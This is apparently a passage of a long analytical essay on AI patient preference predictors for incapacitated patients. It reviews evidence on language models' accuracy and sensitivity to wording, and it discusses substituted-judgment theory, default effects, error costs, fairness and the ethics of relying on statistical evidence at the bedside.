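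Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside a model so that the new texts become more probable. If the texts are Ruth's emails, the model gets better at predicting the next word she would write. Developers hope it also learns enough about her values to answer a question about a ventilator as she would have. That is a large inference, because emails about the garden and the grandchildren contain plenty of information about how she writes but perhaps very little about what she would accept in exchange for a 30% chance of survival.

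Staff could instead leave the model unchanged and put Ruth's texts into the prompt, the input it receives with the question. This is cheaper, makes the texts easy to correct or remove, and lets someone compare the answer with the passages the model was given. The agent that Sim and colleagues tested in Singapore worked roughly like this, with each participant's goals and feedback in its instructions. But a prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, and the model may make little use of that text. If Ruth had made a series of choices between treatments in advance, researchers could also fit a small statistical model to those choices instead of using a language model.

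In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that they were working on a detailed P4 prototype but had not yet completed and formally tested it. They describe the Swiss predictor as "P4-like" because one version used individual preferences. But it learned from survey answers using machine-learning methods other than language models, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a language model could find Ruth's wishes in her correspondence. The evidence for a P4 so far comes mostly from studies in which models predict other choices by individuals.

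### Can language models predict individuals?

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a test of GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments. The researchers created 50 synthetic patients from real patients' choices. Each answered 48 questions that offered two treatments with different survival prospects, health limitations and costs. The researchers gave GPT-4 some of a patient's answers and had it predict others. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, which appears to belong to the same project, reports an average accuracy of 70.5% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%).

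With five sample answers, the model was right 53% of the time, when guessing between the two options would be right 50% of the time. With ten it reached 64%, and further examples helped little. It also did better when the two treatments differed more clearly, as the logistic formula implies, because a large difference in scores makes anyone's choice easier to predict.

Cheng describes the results as comparable to surrogates' accuracy. The percentages are close, but the surrogates in earlier research answered different questions and were not given a set of the patient's previous choices to study. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, notes a more basic problem: the accuracy of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences. If most patients want the same thing, a model can do well by learning what patients in general want, so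 testing whether it has learned an individual's preferences requires patients who disagree.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, ran a test closer to that. They used existing data from 132 people who each made 40 decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and each respondent saw a different set of pairs. The researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions in the prompt and asked them to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. For comparison, they fitted two conventional models to the 20 decisions in the prompt, a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts cases with a short series of yes-or-no tests.

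| Model | Accuracy without the person's decisions | Accuracy with 20 of the person's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
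| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

The examples helped four of the language models and made the other four worse, and the average change was close to zero. The neural network used the same 20 decisions to predict more than four in five of the person's other decisions, so the examples contained plenty of information about the person that the language models mostly failed to use.

These language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost six points. The task also suited the conventional models unusually well because every decision involved the same three characteristics in the same format. Ruth has left a sentence and a remark about her cousin, which a decision tree cannot use. The finding is more useful for people who still have capacity. If they are willing to answer 20 structured questions, a small model fitted to their answers may predict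 their choices better than a language model that reads the answers in a prompt. But the 82% figure comes from choices between strangers who need a kidney, so it can't be assumed to hold when people choose their own treatment.

The best-known evidence for personal simulation comes from a 2024 paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model long interviews with about 1,000 people and had it answer survey questions as each of them. Earp and colleagues cite an accuracy of "about 85%". The participants answered the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and the 85% means that the simulations matched their answers 85% as often as the participants matched themselves. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, a simulation with this score would have predicted 68% of their answers correctly.

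It is reasonable to measure a model against people's own consistency, since no model should have to predict answers that people themselves do not repeat. But the resulting ratio is not comparable to the 68% for surrogates or the 70.6% from Switzerland, which are plain percentages of correct answers. The survey also concerned social attitudes, and the participants had sat for an interview designed to draw them out. A later study by Schröder and others (2025), cited by Dickerson and colleagues, gives reason for caution about such simulations. Minor changes in wording substantially altered the answers, even from models trained specifically to imitate human judgments.

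### Technical objections to the P4

Critics of the P4 point out that language models can change their answers when somebody rewords a question. Earp and colleagues quote one critic who notes that politeness and word choice can affect a model's performance, though neither has anything to do with the patient. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, add that no one would rely on a human surrogate whose position on life support depended on how the doctor phrased the question.

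Earp and colleagues accept that the problem is real but reply that wording sways people too. They also point to technical remedies, such as asking the question in several ways and combining the answers. The kidney study gives some idea of the size of the problem. Dickerson and colleagues presented 14 pairs of patients, then presented them again with the second patient described first. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in 36% of the pairs, GPT-4o in 7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash also changed none, but it changed its choice in 43% of the pairs when the researchers asked about the pairs in a different order. Almost all the changes occurred where the patients had different numbers of dependants, a consideration that the models handled inconsistently anyway.

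Some models give much steadier answers than others, and wording matters most when a model doesn't strongly favor one answer. This is a problem for hospitals, because doctors would consult a predictor mainly about close decisions. Combining several wordings will make the answer steadier, but it can still be wrong. Showing the disagreement may be more useful. If the prediction for Ruth changes when staff ask about stopping the ventilator instead of continuing it, her daughter should know that the system has no clear answer.

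Starke and Jox also worry that a fine-tuned model could reproduce the views most common in its original training data. It might use Ruth's favourite expressions but still give the majority's opinion about ventilators. This would be worse than an obviously generic answer, because a family that recognised her voice would have reason to trust it.

Earp and colleagues think engineers can address this problem. Developers choose how much of the model to adjust and how many times to train it on the personal texts, and these choices affect how far those texts outweigh the earlier training data. They say experiments will have to show how well this works.

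The kidney study gives some support to both sides. Before fine-tuning, the models had strong defaults. When eight of them judged the 14 pairs repeatedly, each went against its own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers, while 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice. Some models also chose differently from most people when the patients differed only in their number of dependants. A P4 might therefore fall back on the model's defaults, which could match neither Ruth's view nor the majority's. Fine-tuning did shift these kinds of defaults. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of the 132 respondents, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining ten from each. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%.

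But the researchers pooled everyone's decisions, so the models learned what this group of people tended to choose. That makes the result better evidence for a PPP than for a P4. In a version of the test with a coin-flip option, the models learned that people sometimes hesitate, but not when a particular person would. They never chose to flip the coin before training and did so fairly often afterwards, but over 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

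Overall accuracy can hide the fallback that Starke and Jox describe, because a P4 that always gave the majority view could score well and still be wrong about every patient who disagreed. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for patients whose wishes differ from the majority's. These patients have the most to gain from a personal prediction, and a system that predicts their wishes poorly adds little to what a survey would show.

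Critics also object to the use of personal texts because people curate what they post on social media and may hide unpopular opinions. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more freely online than face to face, and that signs such as frequent, revealing posts might help identify them. They also observe that patients can feel pressure to present themselves well when discussing future care with a doctor, for instance by stressing family and playing down their wish for independence.

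The comparison with doctors' conversations is fair but limited, because even a patient who is less than truthful with a doctor has answered a question about treatment, while someone who is completely sincere on Facebook may never have mentioned the subject. The stronger part of the reply is that a P4 need not use social media, since it could use interviews, questionnaires and health records instead. But someone would have to collect that material while the patient can still contribute, and the P4 then begins to resemble the advance care planning that many patients never do.

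Old texts can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A 20-year archive could hold firm but conflicting statements, and fine-tuning would blend them unless the developers took account of the dates. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could include material from a patient's last weeks or months, when relatives may not have been in touch. That would be an advantage if recent texts counted for more than old ones.

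Other critics, whom Earp and colleagues also answer, want certainty that a decision matches the patient's preferences and argue that inference from patterns cannot provide it. Surrogates cannot provide it either, and doctors routinely use treatments without fully understanding why they work. A better requirement is that the system report accurate probabilities, so that, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct.

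Starke and Jox doubt that a language model can follow the reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answer that it can at least produce reasons for people to examine. They imagine a P4 that cites a 1990 email in which a patient named John told a friend how sad he was that a stroke had left the friend's father unable to communicate, and added that he would refuse life support in such a condition himself. Such a citation is useful only if someone checks that the email exists. Even a genuine email may have had no effect on the prediction, just as the models in Basu's study acknowledged patients' values without always acting on them, but it would still be good evidence about John. His family could read it, consider what had prompted it and remember whether he ever said anything different. A program that only searched his correspondence could have found the email without making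 a prediction.

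## What would make such a prediction correct?

Starke and colleagues tested their Swiss model on people who could still say what they wanted, although such a predictor is meant for people who can't. Researchers have mostly tested surrogates the same way.

Earp and colleagues give four reasons why those patients cannot supply the right answer. A patient may have left no record of what she wanted. Staff cannot ask her now. If they withhold treatment and she dies, they cannot ask her later. If she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given beforehand, because a severe illness can change what people care about.

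Suppose Ruth's doctors keep her on the ventilator, and a year later she tells her daughter she is glad they did. This would not show that she would have chosen it beforehand. Interviews with survivors like her would also not show whether the doctors had chosen well for such patients in general, because nobody could interview the 70 of every 100 who would have died. Hospitals that stopped treatment would have almost no survivors to interview. Such feedback would make continuing treatment look better than it was.

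Earp and colleagues don't see this as a reason to give up on prediction, since every other way of following an incapacitated patient's wishes has the same problem. They would compare surrogates, a P4 and other methods on the usual hypothetical cases. Researchers could also study people close to losing capacity, predicting each person's wishes from older material and checking the predictions against what the person says shortly before losing capacity, and again if she recovers. In *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences*, a review of 65 publications, Bravo and Bernier also call for research into how well predictors perform in the real world. Such research requires deciding what counts as a correct prediction.

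### What would she have chosen?

Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and M.K. Nielsen argued in *What the patient would have decided* (2007) that the standard of substituted judgment is "indeterminate in content". It does not specify how competent the surrogate should imagine the patient to be. Broström explains in *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007) that it also leaves open the patient's beliefs, values and mood, and the circumstances in which she decides.

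Taken literally, the question of what Ruth would choose if she had capacity is probably about a Ruth who had not had a stroke and so would not need a ventilator. Broström thinks a few clarifications can deal with this objection. The surrogate could imagine, for instance, that Ruth wakes for ten lucid minutes, knowing what has happened to her and that she will soon lose capacity again. Some philosophers have tried to repair the standard with the logic of possible worlds, which treats "what would have happened" as a question about imagined alternatives to the actual world. *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* argues that these repairs, as developed so far, neglect the moral reasons for asking what the patient would have chosen.

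The ten lucid minutes leave much about Ruth's state of mind unspecified. She might know that her chance of survival is 30%, or she might share the optimism of many families. She may or may not have met anyone who needs full-time care and enjoys life. She might be terrified or calm, and she might have the outlook she had at 66, when she wrote the sentence, or at 74, when she had the stroke. She could ask for the ventilator if she were frightened and overestimated her chances, or refuse it if she were calm and well informed. She would have capacity in both cases, and no further fact about her determines which choice the surrogate should follow.

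Broström describes several ways to complete the standard. The surrogate could ask what the patient would have chosen when she last had capacity, or when she was most capable, or what someone of her general character would choose. In Ruth's case, the first might refer to a few confused minutes before the stroke, and the second to when she was 40 with a child at home. The surrogate could also imagine her deciding under favourable conditions, well informed and free from pressure. Broström and his colleagues say anyone who defends the standard must either argue for one of these versions or explain why none is needed. They say the answer should depend on why the patient's hypothetical choice matters.

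Studies of surrogates' accuracy may measure the wrong preference. They record what a person prefers today about an imagined situation, while substituted judgment requires the preference she would hold in that situation. Broström and Johansson argue that it should be the preference she would hold if she knew the facts and had thought them through. Surrogates might be better at identifying this preference than at guessing survey answers, so Broström and Johansson conclude that the usual studies have not shown surrogates to be inaccurate.

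This is a fair criticism of the studies, but it gives little reason to trust surrogates. They might be better at a task nobody has tested, but a developer could claim the same for software. The criticism is more useful as another reason to tell people the survival rates before asking what they want, and to give them time to think.

Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, propose an alternative, the "endorsed life" approach, in which the surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. What she would have chosen is usually good evidence of which option that is, but matching her choice is not the goal. They imagine an unconscious patient who needs intravenous antibiotics but always refused injections. If she refused because of a religious conviction, the surrogate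 has a strong reason to refuse for her. If she refused because of a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless, her past refusals give the surrogate no reason to turn down the antibiotics.

A P4 trained on that patient's medical records could correctly predict that she would refuse. But if her refusals came from the fear she regretted, a surrogate would still be wrong to follow the prediction, on the endorsed life approach. To avoid this mistake, developers would need evidence of what she thought about her own refusals, which her medical records may not contain.

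The approach fills some of the gaps that Broström and his colleagues found. It uses the values a patient held when she last had capacity and ignores any she had given up by then. But it also makes it easy for relatives who dislike a patient's choice to claim that she never really endorsed it. And it may not settle Ruth's case, because we can't tell from her sentence and her remark about the cousin whether she would have valued a life in which she knows her family but needs full-time care. Phillips and Wendler accept that several options can fit a patient's endorsed life equally well, and they regard this as a relief for surrogates, who don't have to search for a single right answer. But it is a problem for anyone scoring a predictor, because neither prediction is a mistake when both options fit.

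### When the answer depends on the asking

The conditions that the standard leaves open matter if they change people's answers, and one experiment suggests that even a mark already on a form can do so. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases to complete one of three real advance directives. All three offered the same options. One form had comfort already marked as the overall goal and life-sustaining treatments already refused. Another had life extension and those treatments already marked, and the third had no marks. Patients could cross out any choice they disagreed with. The main analysis covered the 94 who returned a usable form.

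| Form | Chose comfort, among those who returned the form | Chose comfort, among all patients assigned the form | Refused a feeding tube | Refused resuscitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort already marked | 77% | 50% | 54% | 42% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 47% | 45% | 32% |
| Life extension already marked | 43% | 31% | 26% | 20% |

(The last two columns cover patients who returned the form.)

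The first column has a range of 34 percentage points. If the three groups were otherwise alike, at least a third of these patients would have recorded a different goal if given a different form. This result calls for caution because the difference between the first two forms almost disappears in the second column, which counts everyone who did not return the form as not choosing comfort. The percentages imply that 20 patients chose comfort on each of those forms, but that fewer patients returned the one with comfort already marked. However, the unmarked form listed comfort first, which may have made the effect of the marks look smaller than it was.

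The researchers then telephoned the patients, explained what they had done, read each patient's choices back and offered to change them. Only two of the 95 who had returned a form reconsidered, and neither changed the care they had chosen. Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. The patients' responses are consistent with that, but the calls also gave them another easy default, keeping their answers.

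*Structuring healthcare advance directives* found a similar effect among Chinese cancer patients. When life extension was already marked, 66% kept it, while 37.2% chose it on the comparable form with nothing marked. But 58.1% chose it on a second unmarked form, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which unmarked form is used for comparison.

Preferences also change over time. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) note in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, a review of studies that followed patients over time, that policies promoting directives assume people's choices stay the same even when their health changes. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* and found that in ten of them at least half the patients changed their preferences. Changes were linked to how often researchers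 asked, as one would expect, since each extra interview is another chance to find a change. They were also linked to patients' health, emotions and understanding of their prognosis.

Some goals are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks as they rated the importance of six goals. At least 80% gave stable ratings to each of five goals, including comfort and independence, but only 61% did so for extending life, the goal that bears most directly on Ruth's ventilator. The evidence on stability is also limited. *The stability of treatment preferences* notes that most of it relies on hypothetical scenarios, and *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* reports that most of the research has covered white older adults in North America or Europe.

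Instability in a person's wishes affects directives, surrogates and predictors differently. A directive records the answer someone gave on one form on one day. If it is only evidence of her wishes, it becomes less reliable as she changes. If it is a decision, as Buchanan and Brock argue, her later doubts matter less, provided she could have revoked it and did not.

*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites research in which people were more likely to change their minds about treatments they had not covered in a directive. The patients who most need substituted judgment may therefore be the ones whose old preferences are least reliable. Writing a directive might settle people's views, or people with settled views might be more likely to write one. A daughter who visits every week might notice that a patient's preferences have changed, but a model trained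 on old emails has no way to detect this.

If the changes are random, with equal numbers of people wavering in each direction, they cancel out in a large survey, and a PPP can still estimate what share of a group wants a treatment. But wavering limits how well any model can predict an individual. Suppose everyone has a settled leaning and answers in line with it 82% of the time. They would give the same answer twice about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), and a model that knew every person's leaning would match only 82% of their answers. Default effects do not cancel out. If everyone in a survey gets a form with the same box already marked, the form shifts answers toward that box, and surveying more people does not remove the bias.

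### Counting the errors

Suppose a reliable benchmark shows that 65 of a hospital's 100 patients want resuscitation. A model that predicts 70 of the patients' choices correctly gets only five more right than answering "yes" for everyone. A 2000 study by Smucker and colleagues, listed by Bravo and Bernier, found that the most common preference predicted elderly patients' choices as well as their chosen surrogates did.

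A model's 30 errors could also be of very different kinds. The table compares two invented models.

| Method | Correct | Wants resuscitation, prediction is "no" | Refuses resuscitation, prediction is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 65 | 0 | 35 |
| Model A | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Model B | 70 | 25 | 5 |

If staff followed Model B, they would withhold resuscitation from 25 people who wanted it, compared with five under Model A. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) argues that wrongly withholding resuscitation is the worse error because it is irreversible, whereas doctors and families can review a decision to treat. If wrongly withholding resuscitation is more than twice as bad as an unwanted resuscitation, answering "yes" for everyone does less harm than Model A, even though Model A is more accurate.

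Patients may disagree with Ahmad about which error is worse. Someone who dreads surviving with brain damage might prefer the risk of dying too soon. A hospital that wants to follow patients' values should therefore ask them, while they can still answer, which error they would prefer it to make.

A predictor that reports probabilities lets staff take such answers into account. Suppose a patient thinks wrongly withholding treatment is *k* times as bad as giving treatment she doesn't want, and the predictor gives a probability *p* that she would refuse. The expected harm of withholding is *k*(1 − *p*) and the expected harm of treating is *p*, so staff should withhold treatment only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 80% if wrongly withholding treatment is four times as bad.

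This works only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of refusing would refuse. Researchers can check this in a group but not for Ruth alone, since she would either refuse or not. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 65 of 100 patients would want resuscitation, a model that gave each of them a 65% chance of wanting it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish between them. A better model might give 50 of them a 90% chance and the other 50 a 40% chance. If those figures were accurate, 45 of the first group and 20 of the second would want resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second would then be right 75 times, compared with 65 for predicting "yes" for everyone.

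Earp and colleagues originally wrote that a P4 would need to be only "somewhat more accurate" than surrogates to be useful. They report that Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style objected that this ignores the money and time such a system would take and its risks to data security. Nikola Biller-Andorno and others argued that a P4 should clearly outperform surrogates if hospitals meant to use it to challenge surrogates or settle disputes between them. Earp and colleagues now concede that the required accuracy is not obvious, but think that a P4 no better than a surrogate could still help patients who have nobody to speak for them. No single accuracy percentage could settle this argument, because Models A and B have the same percentage.

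### Choosing between models

Two predictors can be equally accurate and still disagree about a patient. If each is right about 70 of 100 people, and they are never wrong about the same person, they will disagree about 60 of them. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin, 2019) traces such conflicts to choices developers have to make.

Developers first have to decide what information a model may use. Sharadin supposes that victims of long-term domestic abuse were less likely to want palliative care because they believed they deserved to suffer. He thinks a model should leave out a preference with such an origin. He would also leave out a taste for basketball over American football, however well it predicted treatment choices, because people want decisions about their lives to depend on things central to who they are.

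Developers must then decide how much weight to give each remaining factor. Sharadin doubts that any data could show, for example, that ethnicity should always count a third as much as religion for patients who are Asian and Catholic. If accuracy is all that matters, a good answer is to fit a model and use the weights that best predict people's recorded choices. But many combinations of weights may predict about equally well, and someone who thinks religion should count for more because it matters more to patients is not making a claim about accuracy.

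Because well-informed people can disagree about both choices, Sharadin expects hospitals to face several reasonable models with conflicting predictions. He proposes giving the models equal weight, as a spouse and an adult child might share a decision, and treating each prediction as independent evidence.

Giving the models equal weight seems sensible, but it is doubtful that their predictions are independent when they have learned from the same survey. Suppose two models each give Ruth a 70% chance of refusing the ventilator. Starting from even odds, two independent predictions of that strength would raise the probability to about 84%. If both models learned from the same answers, the second may add nothing, and 70% would be more accurate. If one model gave 70% and the other 30%, equal weight would produce 50%, and Ruth's daughter would learn little except that the models could not determine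 what her mother wanted.

### Accuracy across social groups

Sharadin discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man with throat cancer that has spread to his brain. He cannot speak or swallow and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether this means Mr T would want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck to help him breathe. If doctors relied on this pattern, Black patients who wanted less treatment would be given more than they wanted.

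A good overall score can hide poor accuracy for a minority. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 75% of the 80 patients in one group and 50% of the 20 patients in another. It makes 60 + 10 = 70 correct predictions for the 100 patients, but its overall accuracy of 70% doesn't show that it is no better than a coin flip for the smaller group.

Ahmad examines several definitions of fairness that developers might use to correct such problems. Demographic parity requires a system to recommend do-not-resuscitate orders at the same rate in every group. But Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have these orders, partly because of mistrust of medicine and partly because of cultural differences in what they want. A model trained on the orders would learn both, and equalizing the rates would remove real differences in what patients want along with the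 effects of mistrust.

Equalised odds seems a better fit. It requires each kind of error to be equally common in every group, so among patients who want resuscitation, Black patients would be no more likely than white patients to be wrongly predicted to refuse it. Ahmad objects that equal error rates still treat both kinds of error as equally serious. Developers could address this by setting a stricter limit on the worse error for all groups.

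To check for either kind of error, researchers need to know what people in each group want, and a do-not-resuscitate order is a poor substitute for asking them. They also need to survey enough people in each group. If a survey includes only 20 members of a religious minority and the model is right about 14 of them, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so researchers could not reliably tell the model's predictions from coin flips. With 400 people and the same accuracy, the margin would be between four and five points.

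## Does a correct prediction respect the person?

Suppose a predictor that has passed every test of accuracy gives an 80% chance that Ruth would refuse the ventilator, and she would in fact refuse it. If her doctors switch it off because of the prediction, Ruth gets the outcome she would have chosen without making the choice herself. Ethicists disagree about whether the doctors have respected her or only guessed correctly.

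### Choices and predictions

When a patient with capacity refuses a treatment, her doctors may no longer give it to her. Doing so would wrong her, even if it did her good. A prediction that she will refuse does not change what they may do. A surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient who is awake will agree to an operation still has to ask her, and if she says no, he cannot treat her answer as just more evidence to weigh against his prediction. A choice that is out of character is still her decision, even though it would count as a prediction error.

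Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for ranking a stated wish above a predicted one. First, a statement is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed, whereas a predictor can only infer what she is likely to prefer. Second, stating a wish in a directive is an act of deciding, which gives it a moral weight that evidence about preferences lacks. Buchanan and Brock made this second argument, and Funer and Hempeler quote their description of a competent patient's informed choice as "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference".

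The argument from evidence holds only while the person's statement is better evidence than the prediction. Ruth's sentence is eight years old and its word "recover" is ambiguous, so it might be a poorer guide to her choice than a good model. The same argument would then favour the model. The argument from deciding doesn't depend on accuracy, but it applies only to what the person decided. If Ruth used "recover" to mean living independently, she has refused this treatment, and her doctors have a decision to carry out. If she never considered a life like the one she now faces, her sentence is only evidence of what she would choose, and a prediction can be weighed against it.

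Ruth could have given a prediction the same authority as her own choice by telling her doctors to follow it. She didn't, so any authority it has must come from their duty, which may be a serious one, to find out what she would want. But the doctors can set aside a prediction if they find better evidence, and they could not have set aside a refusal unless Ruth herself withdrew it.

### Naked statistical evidence

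*Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares the PPP with a puzzle from the law. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and the court only has to decide who owned the bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in the city and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness thinks the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. In a civil case, Jane only needs to show that her claim is more likely true than false. Even if the witness is right 80% of the time, there is a 96% chance that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company.

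Yet according to Sharadin, the overwhelming majority of American courts would not find for Jane, and most legal scholars think they would be right even if the company ran 999 of every 1,000 blue buses. The court would need evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness who recognised it. Sharadin's argument about patients then runs roughly as follows:

1. It seems wrong to hold someone liable on group statistics alone, however high the percentage.
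2. A PPP supplies only group statistics.
3. Doctors who act on its output make a morally serious decision about one individual, as the court would.
4. The two cases have the same structure, so whatever explains the problem in one should explain it in the other.

He concludes that people should worry about this problem with the PPP in hospital if, and only if, they think the problem is real in court.

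Sharadin supports the comparison with a hypothetical case, stressing that nobody advocates what happens in it. You have an accident, and your directive refuses extensive palliative care in exactly these circumstances. The hospital's ethics board finds that 99.94% of people with your demographic characteristics prefer such care, concludes that you were mistaken about your own preference, and has the doctors provide it. You seem to have a complaint, but it is hard to say what it is. You can't complain that you are less likely to get what you want, because people do misjudge their own preferences, and Sharadin can raise the percentage until it outweighs any given rate of error. Assuming that everyone who doesn't want the care says so, a board relying on the 99.94% figure is more likely to be right than you are if more than about 6 in every 10,000 people who want the care would mistakenly refuse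 it in writing. With a more realistic figure of 80%, more than a quarter of them would have to make that mistake.

Sharadin also argues that you can't complain that the board ignored your directive if you wrote it only to get the treatment you prefer. This is less convincing. A woman who votes only because she wants lower taxes still has a complaint if officials alter her ballot, even if they know a surer way to lower her taxes. You would have much the same complaint if the board had overridden your directive because of your letters or your sister's testimony. The board seems to do wrong in the example by overriding a decision, whatever evidence it uses, so the example doesn't show that using statistics is especially bad.

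### Two grounds for the same 80%

The comparison is cleaner without directives, so suppose Ruth never wrote anything about life support. One hospital has a survey in which 80% of women like her refuse a ventilator in her situation. Another has her letters, and a well-calibrated model that uses them also gives an 80% chance that she would refuse. Either hospital would be wrong in 20 of every 100 such cases. Many people would still prefer the hospital with the letters.

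What Sharadin calls the autonomy diagnosis would explain this by saying that using group statistics treats Ruth's preferences as products of her group. People rarely think they want something because they are, say, unmarried graduates in their thirties. They think they formed the preference for reasons and could revise it. The diagnosis fits poorly even in the court case, where it implies that a verdict for Jane would treat the driver's negligence as caused by his employer's share of the city's blue buses. The court would surely be inferring only who owned the bus.

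Sharadin doubts that the diagnosis works for patients either. He imagines a guest who learns that listeners to National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, tend to prefer wine to ale, and so takes wine to a host who listens to it. The guest must assume some causal connection between listening and liking wine, but he can still believe that the host's tastes are her own. If every outside influence made a choice unfree, hardly any choice would be free. So Sharadin argues that those who think the problem is real must provide an account of autonomy that rules out the PPP without ruling out most of what people do.

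Sharadin is more tempted by the view that relying on statistics only sounds disrespectful. Suppose a host asks her guest why he brought wine, and he says he knows she listens to NPR. She may think he sees her taste as just a side effect of her listening. If he adds that he wanted to bring something she would like and had recently learned of the correlation, she has no good reason to be offended. The philosopher Stephen John, in a reply to Sharadin, agrees that a prediction need not imply anything about what caused the preference, but doubts that people can clear up the misunderstanding so easily when the subject is life or death. Ruth's daughter might well not forgive a doctor who told her that women like her mother usually refuse. But the misunderstanding explains the daughter's hurt better than it explains the preference for the letters. Ruth won't hear what the doctors say, and someone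 who knows exactly what they mean may still think the letters are a better basis for the decision.

Other explanations concern how the evidence is connected to the fact. If Ruth had wanted the ventilator, she would probably have written different letters, but the survey would have come out the same. Some philosophers of law use this distinction to explain the bus case, and it matters in hospital too. Under the survey method, the 20 women in every 100 who want the ventilator are certain to lose it, whatever they had said or done. With the letters, 20 women still suffer from a mistake, but each had some chance to show that she was unusual. That is a good reason to prefer the letters when the two methods are equally accurate, but a weaker reason to accept a less accurate method.

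The difference is also a matter of degree. A survey that asks about religion or marriage already reflects some of people's choices. A model could also be given all of Ruth's letters and still return the majority view no matter what she had written, in which case the letters would protect her no better than the survey.

Relying on bare statistics may also seem wrong because it suggests that nobody looked for better evidence. A judge might wonder why Jane never looked for a dented bus. A hospital that consulted a survey while Ruth's daughter sat outside with a box of letters would have neglected Ruth. But this objection doesn't apply when a patient has no letters or family and the survey is the only evidence anyone can find.

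The case of such a patient also shows a weakness in the fourth step of Sharadin's argument. A court that finds the evidence too weak can dismiss the claim, because the law determines who bears the loss if a claimant fails to prove her case. But doctors must either continue the ventilator or stop it, and if they refuse to consider the statistics, they will base the decision on something else, perhaps their own preferences. Someone could therefore reject naked statistics in court and accept them at the bedside without contradicting herself.

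### Must others share the patient's reasons?

Critics also object that a PPP ignores why patients want what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* attributes a strict version of this objection to John, who holds that people deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she considered or would have considered. Ruth might refuse the ventilator because she dreads dependence, but presumably not because 80% of similar women refuse it. Starke and Jox add that someone could identify a patient's preference by chance, so accuracy is not enough for respect. In their view, respecting a patient means understanding and applying her personal reasoning, which only another autonomous agent can fully do.

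The strict version conflates evidence with reasons. Doctors who consult the survey use the 80% as evidence of what Ruth would want, and their reason for stopping treatment is that she would want them to. Her own reasons for wanting it can be entirely personal.

E.J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler have defended the PPP against this and several other objections based on autonomy. Wendler also helped write the P4 proposal, which replies that critics may be holding software to a higher standard than relatives. If a son knows from a recent conversation that his mother would refuse a ventilator, but not why, few people would say that he fails to respect her by reporting it. The proposal adds that many patients cannot explain their preferences even when doctors ask directly. Earp and colleagues give the example of a grandfather who has a wish about his treatment if he is in a coma with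 less than a 25% chance of recovering his full mental and emotional capacities. His family can act on that wish without knowing his reasons.

That is true as long as the wish covers the case. If his chance is 30%, or if he would recover his memory but not his speech, the family needs to know why he set the limit where he did. Predictors are mainly for cases that no stated wish covers, and those are the cases where reasons matter most. This shows that knowing a patient's reasons helps in reaching the right answer, but not that a right answer reached without them would disrespect the patient.

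The demand for an autonomous agent seems harder to defend. With a paper directive, the respect comes from the people who follow it, and they could show the same respect when they act on a prediction. Starke and Jox anticipate a similar argument and reply that relatives would never feel able, or be allowed, to disregard a model known to be more accurate than they are, so its prediction would in practice determine the decision. They may be right, but this is a claim about how relatives and hospitals would behave, which researchers could test.

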